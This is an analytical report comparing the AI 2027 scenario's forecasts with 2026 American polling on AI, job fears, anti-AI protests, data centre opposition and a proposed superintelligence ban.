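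Pew's net moved only from −40% to −43%, about as much as chance could produce, but younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 47% over the same two years. Gallup also found that young adults had become more negative. The share of 18-to-29-year-olds saying AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% and then 47%. Among all adults, it rose from 31% to 39% in the last year, which ended two years of improvement and returned opinion roughly to its 2023 level.

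Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, who used to be the more worried party. In June 2025 the two were about level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. A year later, as Roser notes, the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats.

A guess in April 2025 that opinion would not change would have missed Pew's latest net by 3 points, YouGov's by 5 and Quinnipiac's by 13. All three nets moved in the direction AI 2027 predicted, but only Quinnipiac's moved by clearly more than sampling error.

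### What forecasters expected

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and forecasting exercises about AI, ran a survey of forecasts for 2026. In one question, participants predicted the net result of YouGov's last American poll of that year on whether AI's benefits for society outweigh its drawbacks. The starting point was −11%, from an August 2025 poll in which 25% thought the benefits were greater and 36% thought the drawbacks were (YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

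The prediction market Manifold ran a matching question, *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*. Its traders may not agree with the people who took AI Digest's survey. They gave a 35% chance to a net below −20% (including 12% to one below −30%), 26% to one from −20% up to −10%, 25% to one from −10% up to zero, and about 15% to zero or better. Their median was around −14%, so they expected a slight decline.

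The rules also allow YouGov's question on positive or negative effects and any other wording that the judge, AI 2027's co-author Eli Lifland, considers comparable. If the judge had been choosing between the two polls from spring 2026, one would have put the result between −20% and −10% and the other below −30%, so the choice of wording could affect the outcome more than public opinion does.

### Can a rating of AI stand in for a rating of its leading company?

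Polls about AI are plentiful, and nearly everybody has a view of it, but there are fewer polls about AI companies and fewer people have an opinion of them. The best evidence on whether views of AI can stand in for views of the companies comes from surveys that covered both with the same respondents. In October, Navigator Research found a net rating of +1% for AI and −9% for OpenAI's Sam Altman, with 65% unfamiliar with him. In September, Quinnipiac's respondents gave AI a net of −19% on good against harm, while 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74% had little or none, a net of −50%. Both comparisons suggest that AI is more popular than the people who run the companies making it.

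By contrast, AI itself seems to poll worse than AI companies. Gallup's question on whether AI does more good or harm closely resembles the one Verasight asked about AI companies a month later, and both offered "equal" as an answer. The negative shares were nearly the same, 39% for AI and 37% for the companies, but only 9% said AI does more good, while 27% said so of the companies. Part of this gap may come from differences in the pollsters' methods. But the NBC poll's −20% for AI was also lower than the −9% Echelon Insights had found for AI companies in January.

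One reason for the difference may be that people who dislike AI do not always blame its makers. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone who worries mainly about scammers and deepfakes could rate AI poorly without disapproving of OpenAI.

How favorably people rate AI is therefore a poor guide to how favorably they rate an AI company. Changes in AI's rating may be more useful, if views of the technology and of the companies respond to the same news. Gallup's survey comes closest to testing this. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in the year that the "more harm than good" share rose by 8 points. But the trust question covers every business that uses AI, and a single year's change is weak evidence that OpenAI's rating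 would worsen when AI's does.

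## Job fears, protests and AI's place among voters' concerns

AI 2027 also makes predictions that approval ratings can't test. In the scenario, fear for jobs causes much of the hostility to OpenBrain, and hostility to AI grows into political pressure. The earliest public behaviour it predicts is a protest by 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026.

### Worry about one's own job and about jobs in general

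Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same poll by a Russian state outlet, adds that Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults from 3 to 24 August and that the share was 13% in 2017 and 20% in 2025. The share therefore rose as much in the last year as in the previous eight. If about 60% of those interviewed had jobs, the margin of error on the one-year change would be 4 to 6 points, so the rise is probably real.

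Of workers aged 18 to 44, 34% feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over. Among all workers in the same poll, a cut to benefits was a more common fear, at 33%, and 24% feared a layoff.

Many more people worry about jobs in general. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first in every state, and 64% of Americans were worried about it. That figure counts everyone who chose "somewhat worried" or higher. "Somewhat worried" was the second-lowest of five answers, so the 64% includes many people who were only mildly worried.

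Anthropic has an interest in these results. It sells tools that people fear will replace them, and it had recently published proposals on job displacement, which look more useful if the public is anxious. Because YouGov did the fieldwork, this interest is most likely to have affected the choice of questions and the low threshold for "worried". Some of the results were also unflattering to AI companies. Only 15% of respondents trusted them to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

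The gap between 64% and 27% is wide enough to suggest that many people who worry about AI and jobs do not expect to lose their own. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't show how many people worry only about other people's jobs, though, because Gallup asked workers about technology, while Anthropic asked everyone, including retired people, about AI.

That matters for the forecast because in AI 2027 people fear that the next wave of models will take their own jobs, which gives them a strong reason to join a march or change their vote. People with a vaguer worry about the labour market can more easily keep a good opinion of ChatGPT.

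Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never use it. If using AI reassures people, its spread will work against the growing fear that AI 2027 expects, though early users may have been more optimistic to begin with. But people with postgraduate degrees, whose work overlaps more with what AI can do, were nearly 10 points more likely to be worried than those with a high school education or less.

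### Measured job losses

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. The total is about one worker in 800 in a labour force of roughly 170 million, while more than one in four workers worry about their own job.

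The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another may replace staff with AI and give a different reason. The count also leaves out people companies never hired, and AI 2027 expects much of the damage there, with hiring of new programmers nearly stopping by July 2027. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

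So far, fear of losing jobs to AI is far more common than measured job loss, and AI 2027 predicted that this would still be true in October 2027. Few worried people can have lost a job to AI themselves, so their fear must come mostly from what they read, what executives predict, or what they have seen the tools do. That fear could grow quickly even if the unemployment rate doesn't change.

### Whether job fear causes the hostility

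Anthropic's survey ranks fears by how common they are, which doesn't show which ones turn people against AI companies. A better test would be to ask the same people about their worries and about the companies, then check whether job fear predicts disapproval among people who are equally worried about everything else. A stronger test would be an experiment in which some people read about layoffs and others read about electricity bills or child safety before they all rate the same company.

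The indirect evidence is mixed. In favour of AI 2027's account, workers' fear of obsolescence rose by seven points in the year to August 2026, and the share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose by eight in the year to May. Younger people are more worried about their jobs, and young adults' views of AI have also worsened most. But each trend covers only one year, and anything else that worsened young people's views of AI could have produced the same pattern.

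Several other fears are nearly as widespread. In Anthropic's survey, 56% worried that people would depend on AI and lose the ability to think for themselves, and 52% worried about misinformation. A Quinnipiac University poll found in September that 73% were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) attributes the backlash to electricity prices, the environment and the wealthy getting richer, as well as jobs.

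The public's priorities for government action also suggest that job fears are only part of the explanation. Respondents to Anthropic's survey most wanted the government to act on privacy (56%), child safety (52%) and liability for harm (49%), none of which would protect jobs. In AI 2027, by contrast, the White House responds to public anger with job training and unemployment insurance.

Comparing job fears with the ratings of AI companies gives the strongest reason for doubt. In late 2025, 64% of Americans had at least some worry about AI and jobs. In January 2026, Echelon Insights found that 44% of voters had an unfavourable view of AI companies. If both figures held for the same population, at least a fifth of people worried about job loss without viewing the companies unfavourably. For 60% to disapprove of OpenBrain because of jobs, almost everyone with even a mild worry would have to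 blame the company. Stronger worry could raise disapproval to that level, but so could a second cause, such as a scandal or a sharp rise in electricity bills.

### How many people call AI the country's main problem

In *Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup reports answers to the open-ended question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The results have no separate category for AI. In September 2026, 1% of respondents named the closest category, "advancement of computers/technology", while 26% named the government and 17% named inflation.

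Some people anxious about AI might answer "jobs", which Gallup would count in a different category. But only 1% named unemployment or jobs, so even if all of them had AI in mind, the total would be about 2%.

AI 2027 forecasts that 20% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027. In one of its endings, that puts AI at the top of Gallup's list. The same share would have ranked second in September 2026, behind the government. In the scenario, the rise follows the leak of the memo about Agent-4, so the 1% a year earlier is not evidence against the forecast. It is also compatible with the AI Futures Project's separate prediction of 4% for 2027. But it does show that current job fears are far from enough to make AI a leading national concern.

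AI was not among the top issues in the November midterm elections either. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reported for Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities.

Issue polls can give very different figures for AI depending on how they ask the question. An open question records only the issues people think of unprompted. Asking people to rate the importance of each issue will produce much higher figures, because one person can call ten issues extremely important.

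A third kind of question has people choose one issue from a fixed list, as YouGov does in its surveys for *The Economist*. If the list omits AI, someone afraid of losing work to it will probably pick jobs or the economy. If the list includes AI, some people will choose it who would never have thought of it themselves. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 citizens from 20 to 23 November which issue was most important to them, and asked separately whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether regulation should increase. Large majorities can say yes to questions like the last two even if very few people vote based on AI.

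Giving people a list of answers can affect a poll's results. In Anthropic's survey, which listed 20 harms, 64% of people were worried about AI taking jobs. About 1% named technology when Gallup asked about the country's problems without a list. The list explains only part of this gap, because the two surveys asked about different things. But a poll in which 20% picked AI from a list would not fulfil AI 2027's forecast, because one of its endings refers to Gallup's poll by name.

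### The protest forecast for late 2026

The largest anti-AI protest with a reasonably clear count took place on 21 November 2026, when PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to the development of advanced AI, drew about 1,000 people. Mills (2026) reports the figure in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* and says PauseAI called the rally its largest to date, but does not name the city.

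Earlier counts are less certain. PauseAI (2026), which helped to organise a march past AI companies' offices in London on 28 February, said that more than 300 people took part. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* gave the organisers' estimate as up to 500, and a marcher writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) recalled thousands. The lower figures are more believable because organisers rarely undercount their own marches. PauseAI also probably would not have called a rally of 1,000 its largest in November if thousands had come in February.

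A new nonprofit called Irreplaceable organised the protest with the widest reach, a walkout on 20 October in 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen people at OpenAI's San Francisco office, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one campus. A national turnout of 10,000 would have required an average of 200 people per site.

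| Protest in 2026 | Attendance | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| March to Virginia's state capital, around February | 200 (Platformer) | Data centres |
| March in London, 28 February | 300 to 500 (PauseAI, Platformer) | AI companies and their chief executives |
| Protest at OpenAI over its military work, early March | About three dozen (Platformer) | OpenAI |
| Walkout in 50 cities and campuses, 20 October | Dozens at each of two sites (KQED, News 12) | AI development, with demands on Congress |
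| PauseAI rally, 21 November | About 1,000 (Mills) | Advanced AI systems |
| March in London, 5 December | Hundreds (Mills) | AI expansion and data centres |

There is no sign that any anti-AI protest in Washington had come near 10,000 people by early December. The forecast period runs to the end of the month, but the forecast looks clearly wrong. PauseAI's November rally, which may not have been in Washington, was a tenth of the forecast size. A larger protest may have been overlooked because it wasn't described as anti-AI. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, a participant guessed that people with other motives, such as opposition to data centres, had held bigger protests.

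Established movements can draw crowds much larger than 10,000. Organisers of a Boston rally against the Trump administration in March 2026 claimed that more than 180,000 people attended, GBH News (2026) reported. Americans were willing to protest in 2026, but very few did so about AI.

PauseAI's British branch estimated in *One year of PauseAI UK* that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would grow from 1,000 in November 2026 to 10,000 around October 2028. If AI 2027's calendar ran at 65% of its original speed, the Washington protest would fall in about November 2027, so the movement is behind even the slower schedule.

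The miss is evidence against AI 2027's view of how fast hostility turns into action, and it occurred in the part of the scenario that AI 2027 treats as better grounded. It is much weaker evidence about approval ratings. Ten thousand people are about 0.003% of Americans, and a protest depends far more on organisers and a few committed supporters than on what most of the public thinks.

The protesters' reasons are also broader than AI 2027 suggests. One organiser told the February protesters that they were marching over safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the Women's March. Such a coalition can recruit from many causes, but its members may disagree about what they want from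 OpenAI.

### Data centres, the midterms and a proposed ban

Opposition to AI is strongest when it concerns local data centres. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of an AI data centre in their area, and 48% strongly oppose it (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). By comparison, 21% of voters told Echelon Insights they had a very unfavourable view of AI companies.

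Much of the opposition to data centres may have little to do with AI companies. People often resist large industrial buildings near their homes, and data centres use a lot of electricity and water. Someone who opposes a nearby data centre may still use ChatGPT every day. Fear of losing jobs doesn't explain the opposition well either, because residents are turning down projects that create work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which is more than all the layoffs that companies have attributed to AI, though those construction jobs are often temporary and many go to people from elsewhere.

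Local opposition appears to affect the companies. Developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid community resistance, according to figures from the data service Heatmap Pro cited by Axios. Some of the increase may reflect the building boom, since more proposals mean more cancellations. But in a note about the midterms' risks to markets, Morgan Stanley analysts described public pushback as an emerging limit on construction.

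Democrats won control of Congress in November. Investors worried that this would slow data centre construction, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), but their worry doesn't show that data centres helped Democrats win. The issues voters ranked highest suggest that AI had at most a small direct effect on the result nationally. It could have mattered more in places with a disputed project, or indirectly, if voters blamed data centres for their electricity bills and thought of those bills as an economic issue.

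In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching AI proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

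In AI 2027, many legislators make stopping AI their top priority only after the leak of October 2027. The bill came 13 months earlier and without a leak, but it has only two sponsors, far fewer than in the scenario's broad revolt. The bill would restrict the leading AI companies more than any data centre protest could, whether or not the public disliked them, so support for a ban is a poor measure of public approval of OpenAI.
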